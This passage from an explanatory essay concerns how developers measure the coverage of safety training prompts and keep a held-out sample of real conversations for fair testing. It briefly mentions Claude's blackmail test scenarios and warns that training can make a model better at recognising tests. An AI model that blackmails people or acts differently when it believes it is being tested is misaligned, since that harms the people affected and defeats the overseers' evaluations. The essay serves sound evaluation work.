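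The new prompts may have worked by giving the model harmless examples close to the harmful ones, much as matched prompts reduced needless refusals in Xue and colleagues' experiments. If the new prompts had mainly taught the model to refuse rare kinds of harm, one would expect a different result. The existing examples and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset that language models also wrote, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would do with real users.

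### Features are not situations

Li, Wu and colleagues measure coverage in a similar way. They take the relevant features that a reference dataset activates and calculate what share of them the training set also activates. In their toxicity experiments, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance, while ordinary measures of variety in wording or meaning were only weakly related to performance. This is good evidence that features capture something useful that the other measures miss.

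A prompt set can cover every feature and still miss some user situations, because both methods count a feature as covered if a single example activates it. One prompt about pills, another about an insurance form and a third in Cebuano could cover all the relevant features of the woman's conversation even though no prompt combines them, and the right response often depends on the combination. Features from a single layer may also fail to represent anything the model computes over several steps, a limitation that Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests on mathematics and coding.

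The result also depends on the comparison data. *Qwen-Scope* started from safety data and a model's judgment of relevance, which can't show which missing features matter to users. A developer could instead compare the prompts with a random sample of real conversations. The method would then find content that appears in users' conversations but not in the prompts, including content nobody thought to make a cell for. The developer would still have to count combinations separately. *Qwen-Scope* describes feature coverage as a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

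### Keeping a test the repair hasn't touched

Once a developer trains a model against a discovered failure, tests for that failure are no longer fair, as happened with Claude's blackmail scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training also makes remaining problems harder to detect.

This can also happen by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about training that affected a model's written reasoning, warns that developers can easily apply training pressure to things they meant to hold out. For example, training on prompts that only superficially resemble a staged temptation might make the model better at recognising tests.

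A held-out reference sample guards against this. The developer of the Cebu chatbot could draw 4,000 real conversations at random and split them in half before anyone reads them, assigning all of a user's conversations to the same half so that one person's habits don't appear in both. The team would use one half to find gaps and write new prompts. It would hide the other half from everyone who writes seeds, instructions or filters, and remove any training prompt that closely copies a hidden conversation.

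Suppose each half has 130 conversations in cells with too few prompts. After the repair, that number falls to 10 in the open half and 50 in the locked half. The developer appears to have closed 92 percent of the gap when measured on the open half, but the locked half gives the fairer figure, 62 percent. Much of the difference would come from cells that happened to be absent from the open half, so nobody wrote prompts for them.

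The developer can also run the trained model on the 130 locked conversations to see whether the new prompts changed its behaviour. If it fails in none of them, its failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 2.3 percent, so detecting serious but rare failures requires a larger sample.

The locked half becomes a less reliable test the more the developer uses it. If the developer trains ten versions of the model and releases the one that scores best on the locked half, that score will somewhat overstate the model's performance, even though no locked conversation entered the training data. If a failure in the locked half is serious enough to fix, the developer should fix it, move that conversation to the open half, and draw a new locked sample from recent traffic before measuring again.
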